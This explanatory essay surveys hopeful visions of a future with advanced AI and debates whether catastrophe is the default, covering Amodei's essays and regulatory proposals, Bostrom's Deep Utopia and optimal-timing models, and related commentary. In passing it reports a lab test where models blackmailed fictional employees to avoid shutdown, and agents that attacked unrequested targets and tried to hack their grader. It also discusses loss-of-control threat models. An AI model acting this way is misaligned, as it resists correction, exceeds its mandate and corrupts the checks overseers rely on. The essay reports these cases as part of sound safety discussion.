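# Positive visions of a future with advanced AI, and why many expect catastrophe by default

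## What counts as good, catastrophic and default

Positive visions of advanced AI are accounts of how human life could go well after AI systems surpass people at most work. Heads of AI companies, philosophers and forecasters have written them. Some describe cured diseases and great wealth, others describe institutions, and a few give a timeline for getting there. Many of these authors also think a good future is less likely than extinction, permanent rule by a few people, or a slow loss of human influence, at least if governments and companies carry on as they are. Other writers expect things to go well without special effort. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, but some of it comes from authors using the same words to mean different things.

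### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives three ways a system could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then changes society on that scale. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or it could cause the change directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. A system could qualify without having many human abilities.

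Superintelligence is much broader, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

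As of December 2026, AI outdoes people at many intellectual tasks, though not yet at every one. Genewein and colleagues list some recent examples. AI has proved that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. It has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. It has also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* In software, AI moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Work at this level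 can take a lot of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), but the price is falling. If the compute cost of a fixed task drops fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that much current safety research uses the term more narrowly, to mean only "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows the intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society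 as a whole. The choice matters because an AI system aligned with its owner would help a would-be dictator as reliably as it would help a hospital.

In the same glossary, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there were enough disruption. Catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most people's control over their future, whether to AI systems or to a small group of people. A coup by a handful of executives with perfectly obedient AI would therefore be a catastrophe, even though alignment had worked.

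### Survival, power and the quality of life

The coup helps separate three questions that discussions of AI often treat as one: whether humanity survives, who holds power, and how good life is. An autocrat with obedient AI might keep everyone alive, healthy and rich. A democratic world might avoid every disaster and still make a lasting moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, if computer programs can have experiences that matter.

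The philosopher William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future is, on average, if that loss does not happen. A takeover by misaligned AI counts as a failure to survive even if some people live through it. MacAskill calculates that Flourishing has far more room for improvement than Surviving.

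This product has no separate factor for power. MacAskill puts AI takeover under Surviving but treats the concentration of power among humans as a problem for Flourishing, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after AGI as one way to keep humanity's options open. This classification is reasonable, but it means that a high chance of "survival" does not imply a low chance of catastrophe in the sense above.

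The best-known hopeful accounts are mostly about the quality of life. Foresight Institute's *After AGI* summarizes the promises of three AI company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic foresees a century of biological progress in a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI foresees massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind foresees the end of all disease. All of this could happen without settling who governs. Abundance also wouldn't settle contests over status, because one person's gain in status is another's loss however rich everyone becomes.

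### Why disaster is easier to agree on

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), tries to map what people hope for beyond this shared baseline. It starts from the observation that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Extinction, mass suffering and permanent disempowerment are bad under nearly every value system. But anyone describing a good future has to choose among a huge number of possible arrangements and make value judgements that many readers will reject.

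Extinction would defeat almost any goal, so a monk and a utilitarian can both oppose it without agreeing on anything else. Once they are safe from it, their goals start to compete. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* makes the same claim about human values in general. These claims are impressions rather than measurements, but the history of utopian writing gives them some support. MacAskill points out in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, confident descriptions of the perfect society have tended to look dystopian to later readers.

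People also disagree about what counts as a disaster. Some see a handover to flourishing AI successors as something like one generation giving way to the next; the survey cites the roboticist Hans Moravec and parts of the economist Robin Hanson's writing. It leaves out such visions because people disagree so much about whether they are positive. Calling a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe is therefore a value judgement. Someone who rejects it could agree with every factual forecast about AI and still classify the outcomes differently.

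### Destinations and processes

The survey groups the remaining visions into five overlapping clusters, which it treats as ingredients that people can combine.

| Cluster | Central idea | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance and cooperation | AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so cheap, that fighting over shares stops paying | Defence stays easier than attack, and nobody gains a decisive lead first |
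| Liberal pluralism | Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone may leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave, even against superintelligence |
| Waypoint futures | Society puts off permanent choices while it learns more | Learning is worth the delay, and temporary institutions do not harden |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in return for survival | People have leverage, or the AI systems have their own reasons to keep the deal |
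| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection and acts on it | The extrapolation is faithful, though nobody can easily check it |

A cosmic bargain specifies a destination, a particular division of the universe, and succeeds only if that division comes about. Liberal pluralism, waypoint futures and abundance describe processes ("generators" in the survey). They specify conditions under which good outcomes should keep emerging, but leave the outcomes open. This difference matters for lock-in, which is when a set of values, a ruling group or some other state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. People who are sure of the destination have a reason to lock it in, while those who trust a process see lock-in as the main way to fail.

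Preference extrapolation fits neither label neatly. Its best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which a powerful AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure, which makes it a process, but one that people delegate to a machine. The system would act only where those considered wishes strongly agreed, and it would visibly halt if it found no such agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is less ambitious. It drops the assumption that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint, and aims for many actors pursuing many different human goals.

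Processes are mostly the humbler choice, but they too need some permanence. For example, a rule against permanent rules must itself be permanent to work, and a right to leave any community needs an enforcer whose authority nobody can leave. The survey suggests that constitutions are a partial solution because they are hard, but not impossible, to amend. This works tolerably among people of roughly equal ability, but it is much less clear how it would work if some parties were vastly more capable than the court enforcing the constitution.

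A person's preferred cluster often depends on beliefs that have little to do with utopia. Someone who mainly fears that individuals will use AI for mass destruction will tolerate more concentrated power than someone who mainly fears tyranny. If attack has the advantage over defence, a world of many independent powers looks unstable, and a single authority may look like the lesser evil. If moral questions have true answers that a capable enough mind could discover, it makes more sense to let one such mind work them out.

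### The missing transition

Most of the visions describe a stable world but not the years between today's AI and that world. According to the survey, this is their main weakness, and it is most severe in visions that picture abundance without defining it.

The argument that abundance makes cooperation worthwhile may well hold once everyone is rich and well defended. Before then, AI systems are taking over AI research, the institutions for bargaining do not yet exist, and who will hold power is unsettled. Anyone who expects the coming order to last has a reason to seize as much as possible before it is established, and the survey warns of such a "last scramble". The theory explains why the end state would be stable but not how to reach it, which is the part that people alive now could act on.

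This is one author's reading of a particular literature. According to the survey, its visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, so a search through religious or non-Western thought might find something different. Still, others have formed the same impression. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reported that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". An earlier overview, *Positive visions for AI* (Laine and Hinder, 2024), observed that visions of AI's benefits had shrunk as the technology drew nearer.

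One exception is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presented in July 2026. The plan is an attempt to describe the path, and it depends on a joint regulatory regime for AI.

### What "default" means

The default trajectory is what an author expects if governments and companies make no major deliberate change of course. A default forecast is therefore conditional, unlike a forecast of what will actually happen. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a change of course has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent with the change and 50 per cent without it. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50, or 26 per cent. This person can consistently expect a good outcome and think the default is as likely as not to be catastrophic.

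Authors also attach different conditions to "default". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in loss of control "absent specific countermeasures". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 about the current trajectory towards general-purpose systems that act on their own. If a company took strong countermeasures but kept building such systems, Cotra's condition would no longer apply to it, but Bengio's would.

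There is also no agreement on where present technical trends lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will have levelled off near current capabilities, slowed, continued steadily or accelerated dramatically.

Expectations about the result differ even more. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, expects misaligned superintelligence to disempower and wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects technology and markets to feed a cycle of growth that ends scarcity. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities to shape technology and free it from existing systems it considers oppressive. MacAskill sees little reason to expect market and geopolitical pressures, left to themselves, to produce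 a future anywhere near as good as it could be.

One reader of MacAskill's essay replied that markets might be the best route available. Governments would keep any single superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm others, and let a good future emerge. Another reader objected that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that a world with billions of people still in poverty can meet that condition. The first reader agreed that the plan had to include redistribution, and suggested that existing tax and welfare institutions might grow along with the economy. This default is optimistic but relies heavily on government, and it is debatable whether antitrust rules robust to superintelligence would count as a "major deliberate change of course".

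## Amodei's vision of rapid scientific progress

Dario Amodei trained as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what life could be like five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, if everything goes right. He expects market forces to deliver the technology and many of its benefits more or less by default, unless the risks derail everything. He thinks the size of those risks depends on what people do. He gives no probability that everything will go right.

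### What intelligence can speed up

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and it works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and human staff. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

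How much such a country would speed things up depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Extra intelligence helps a project only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five limiting factors. Intelligence can't speed up some processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, which takes days. Data may be missing, which is why particle physicists have more theories than they can test. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power extends predictions only slightly further ahead. People set limits through laws, habits and the need for consent. The fifth factor is physical laws, which can't be broken.

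Intelligence can work around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would hardly matter. In 2024 he thought AI would probably build better AI, but that the effects would be smaller than people might imagine because the other limits would still apply.

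Amodei's most careful argument is about biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or changing them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came late. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. This tenfold speed-up is the basis for his best-known claim, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He doubts that it could fit a century into a single year, because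 some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

With ten times as many major discoveries, Amodei's forecast would hold even if those discoveries drove only half of progress in biology and the rest continued at its old pace. Biology would then advance 5.5 times as fast, making 55 years of progress in a decade, which is within his range. The tenfold figure is weaker because it is his guess, as a former biologist, from a list of successes. Such a list cannot show how many good ideas failed for lack of money, data or a working experiment.

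Clinical trials are another obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, though the pandemic presumably helped. He sounded more concerned in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will overwhelm the system unless governments reform it. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and control groups.

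### The predictions

| Area | What Amodei predicts or hopes for, 5–10 years after powerful AI | What it mostly depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; 95% or more off cancer cases and deaths; prevention of Alzheimer's; lifespans of about 150 years | Technology, plus faster drug approval |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction; help with everyday anger, anxiety and poor focus | Technology |
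| Poverty | About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries; 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" | Aid, competent institutions, and governments willing to take AI's advice |
| Governance | Democracies lead in AI and keep their lead; fairer courts and better public services | Political choices |
| Work | People stay economically useful for a while, then the economy needs a new design | Political choices nobody has yet worked out |

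Amodei extrapolates the lifespan figure from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He considers another doubling "on trend" for a century's worth of progress. But the earlier rise came mostly from keeping children alive, as he acknowledges. Slowing ageing is a different problem, and no one could confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150.

Amodei expects progress on mental illness to come from new drugs and genetics, more precise tools for measuring and stimulating neurons, ideas from the study of artificial neural networks, and better behavioural therapy. Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities may be harder to treat because they seem to involve the structure of the brain.

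Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and corruption undermines good plans. He hopes for growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from technologies that spread by themselves, as mobile phones did in Africa. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 of GDP per person to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so even after ten years the region would be slightly below China's figure of roughly $13,000, and population growth would lower the amount per person further. He says this would not happen by default.

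Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace and democracy, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the supply chain for AI chips, scales up quickly and denies chips and chip-making equipment to its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it, until even hostile states found it better to join than to compete. In June 2026 Amodei added conditions of membership, including following common safety rules, defending other members and rejecting AI-powered repression at home. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs.

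Under this plan, democracies would need to hurry, which is in tension with Amodei's later call to slow down. He has since tried to reconcile the two by combining domestic limits with tighter controls on what China can buy.

Amodei is vaguest about work. In the short run, he expects people to specialize in whatever AI does relatively badly. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so cheap and capable that the present economic system will stop making sense. He suggests a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but nobody has done a good job of imagining the rest. He worries less about whether people will find meaning, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and enjoy plenty of things that earn no money.

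### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is almost entirely about the transition, which his 2024 essay barely covers. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, and gives five answers: the geniuses' own goals, terrorists who use them, a state or company that uses them to seize power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects.

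Amodei rejects the argument that because power helps with almost any goal, AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, seek it. In his experience, models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. They learn many human-like characters from their training text, and later training selects among these. He still thinks something could go badly wrong. In one laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down, and models from other companies often did the same. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. At that point he wanted mild safety rules, mainly laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and safety incidents, with stronger rules to follow if the evidence became more worrying.

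By June, Amodei thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models posed serious risks to cybersecurity, and he now wanted a regulator similar to the agency that certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release.

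Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities, for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, the feedback loop he had played down in 2024. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

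Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

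Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is an outline for legislation. Its five measures, which Stanton (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, are these:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
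- Outside evaluators would work in each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait before it could help improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei considered capping the compute used for capabilities research. He now prefers to have an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, which gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train models and is the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

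Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He backs three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to keep China from catching up, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. But Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors. As Parekh noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), that wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he proposes that the law require. Congress may not act soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected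 the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### Who gets the power and the money

The 2024 essay leaves both questions largely open, and in January Amodei gave a fuller answer. John D. Rockefeller's fortune once equalled about 2 per cent of US GDP, or $600 billion in today's economy. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, and Amodei could imagine AI producing fortunes in the trillions. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, and may stop working if that need disappears. He proposes progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and a revival of large-scale philanthropy. The June proposals add wage insurance and, if job losses prove large and lasting, long-term income support. He describes most of this as buying time, and hopes AI will help to work out how to share things out once it can do everything.

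He also names AI companies as a danger, ranking them below the Chinese government, democracies that might use AI against their own citizens, and other undemocratic states with large data centres. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that is meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust elects most of the board, but the founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which they can do without losing that vote.

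Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a similar problem between countries. The institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, one group of democracies can't manage them alone. It would give the authority to certify or restrict dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. Amodei's third step does include authoritarian governments, but he doubts that anyone could easily verify their compliance.

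### Anthropic's motives

Others doubt that Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested slowing down. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

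Some of the plan fits the charge of regulatory capture. Tests and resident evaluators burden small companies more than large ones, and a limit on pace favors whoever is ahead. But a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a weak federal law that overrides the states and protects it from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. His thresholds would also bind the companies with the strongest models first, including his own. In September he wrote that Anthropic would keep advocating regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. In November he added that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single defector could endanger everyone.

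On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement with harsher criticism. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

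Anthropic has long called its position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious companies at the front (quoted in Lawfare). In the November essay, Amodei describes how he thinks this helps. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

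Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence and even its best safety practices fall well short of what is needed. He adds that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. The recruiting story is also evidence about practices that are easy to adopt, and it is harder to tell whether rivals will copy more demanding ones, such as delaying a model. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September, the month of Amodei's first call, but the incident with its own agents would explain the pause just as well.

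### Handing decisions to AI

On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

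His essays mostly support him. In 2024 Amodei wrote that governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI system, and that he was not proposing to replace judges. But the same essay suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might bring poor countries 10 per cent growth, and describes a possible future economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for, using a judgement ultimately derived from human values. Setting a country's interest rates is a task, like driving a car, but it is also a large part of governing.

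## Bostrom's account of life in a solved world

Amodei worries little about whether people will find meaning once AI does their jobs, because most people already enjoy things that earn no money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the problem extends beyond jobs. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was mostly about what could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he instead supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth it brings, and asks what they would then live for.

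### Five kinds of utopia

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* points out that most utopias in literature still have problems but handle them better. For example, goods are scarce but the government shares them fairly, and people fall ill but get good free care. Bostrom goes much further and sorts utopias by how much they leave for people to do.

| Kind of utopia | What defines it | What people still need to do |
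| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance and culture | Excellent laws, institutions and customs | Work, and share out what is scarce |
| Post-scarcity | Plenty of material goods for everyone | Perhaps some of the work that produces them |
| Post-work | Machines do all the economic work | Look after their own fitness, learning and homes |
| Post-instrumental | No practical goal requires human effort | Nothing, if all they want is the result |
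| Plastic | People can also reshape their bodies and minds at will | Choose what kind of person to be |

The big step is from the third kind to the fourth. Someone without a job still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Spanish, but in a post-instrumental world a drug maintains the muscles and a machine writes the Spanish into the brain. The plastic world adds what Bostrom calls "autopotency", the power to change one's own mental states directly, so people can even choose not to be bored. Some scarcity remains, since only one person can be the world's best at something.

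### Which reasons for acting survive

People do most things as a means to something else. If a machine can deliver the same result immediately, better and for free, the practical reason for the effort disappears. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss of practical reasons for effort "deep redundancy". Amodei's answer deals only with shallow redundancy, since a happily retired person still has things that need doing, such as weeding the garden.

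Bostrom has five replies, each arguing that a different part of a good life could survive. Pleasure is the easiest to preserve, because a plastic world could supply as much of it as anyone wanted. He thinks intellectuals tend to dismiss this too quickly. But many people would pity a creature that sat in a corner feeling wonderful, so his second reply is that the pleasure could come with worthwhile experience, such as understanding a theorem or seeing how beautiful something is. People could have both the pleasure and the experience without doing anything.

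The third reply is that people can do things simply because they value doing them. The fourth is artificial purpose, where people adopt a goal because pursuing it is worthwhile. In golf, for example, the aim is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so having a robot carry it there wouldn't achieve the aim. The last is that people have ties to one another and to their traditions, and only a particular person can provide some of the things they want from each other.

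Suppose a woman is learning the cello. Today she might hope to earn money from it, fill the house with music, train her concentration, enjoy playing, master something difficult, and please her grandmother, who left her the instrument and wanted her to learn it. A post-work world removes the first reason. A post-instrumental world removes the next two, because machines play better and a pill improves concentration. In a plastic world she could wake up as a virtuoso, or feel the joy of playing without touching the cello.

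She can still want to master it by practising, and no shortcut will satisfy that wish, because practice is part of what she wants. But this purpose is fragile, because she could delete the wish as easily as install the skill. On a bad day, she has to ask herself why she keeps it. Her grandmother's wish is more durable, because editing her own mind would not remove it. The same is true of three friends' wish to play quartets with her in particular.

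Raising a child is a harder case. Machines could change the nappies and might patiently explain fractions, but a child who loves her father wants him, and replacing him would break a relationship that matters to both of them. If machines were better at the whole job, however, a father who insisted on doing it himself might be giving his child a worse upbringing for the sake of his own sense of purpose. The values Bostrom expects to survive work best where failure does little harm to anyone.

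### Challenge and novelty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also proposed that AI act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, finished a series of essays on the same problem in January 2009. The subject, which he called Fun Theory, includes the question of whether people will ever run out of fun. His first piece of advice in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) is to picture a typical day in the life of someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while. A poor and exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but might be much less delighted two months later.

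The essays put great weight on novelty and challenge. A new puzzle is fun when solving it teaches something, so the thousandth puzzle of the same type is barely new. Much cleverer people would exhaust each type sooner, and LessWrong's *Fun theory* describes the fear that enhanced minds could run out of challenges and become extremely bored. Yudkowsky answers that greater intelligence also opens up new kinds of problem, provided people grow at a pace that lets them enjoy each stage. Bostrom is less sure that this works indefinitely. A mind that can be reshaped need never feel bored, but its life could still become objectively less interesting, and he suspects that people make their largest discoveries, such as that other people exist, in infancy.

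Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to do with the machines. Bostrom takes their abilities as given and asks what is left for people. Yudkowsky wanted to limit how much AI does for people so that they remain the main characters in their own lives, and he criticized Iain M. Banks's Culture novels for letting godlike Minds overshadow the humans. Such a limit keeps the challenges real in one sense, because nobody can call on the machine for help. But someone has chosen to withhold that help, and a person in pain might reasonably object to suffering in order to keep life challenging.

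Bostrom was once far less troubled by purpose. His *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is addressed to a present-day human by one of that person's possible future selves, who urges the reader to make this future happen by securing a longer life, a better mind and greater happiness. In the Medieval Middle's *Letter from Utopia* (2007) quotes a passage from an early version that describes the task as growing up and says people will need new capacities to live at the writer's level. The letter gives its human reader plenty to do, whereas *Deep Utopia* considers the life of the future self who wrote it.

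### What the book assumes

Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom starts from a future in which humanity has already met the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. The book therefore doesn't explain how to meet them or estimate how likely that is. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, objects to the further assumption that creatures very much like Bostrom keep full and eternal control of AI that does everything better than they do. He found it hard to care much about these creatures' problem, and still thinks compelling utopias are hard to imagine.

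Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) finds Bostrom cautious about endorsing any feature of utopia but plainly unhappy with the world as it is. In a footnote in his book, Bostrom imagines alien visitors who care above all about preserving Earth's ecosystem, predators included. His next argument also starts from his unhappiness with the present world.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts many of these deaths as a harm of delaying superintelligence, which might cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for another paper.

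In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched successfully, everyone's risk of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

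A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and g the fraction of it that research removes each year. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by five percentage points. Only 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes in that year, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later year cuts the risk by less. The best time to launch in this case is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent and 21 per cent of today's population has died. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

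| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

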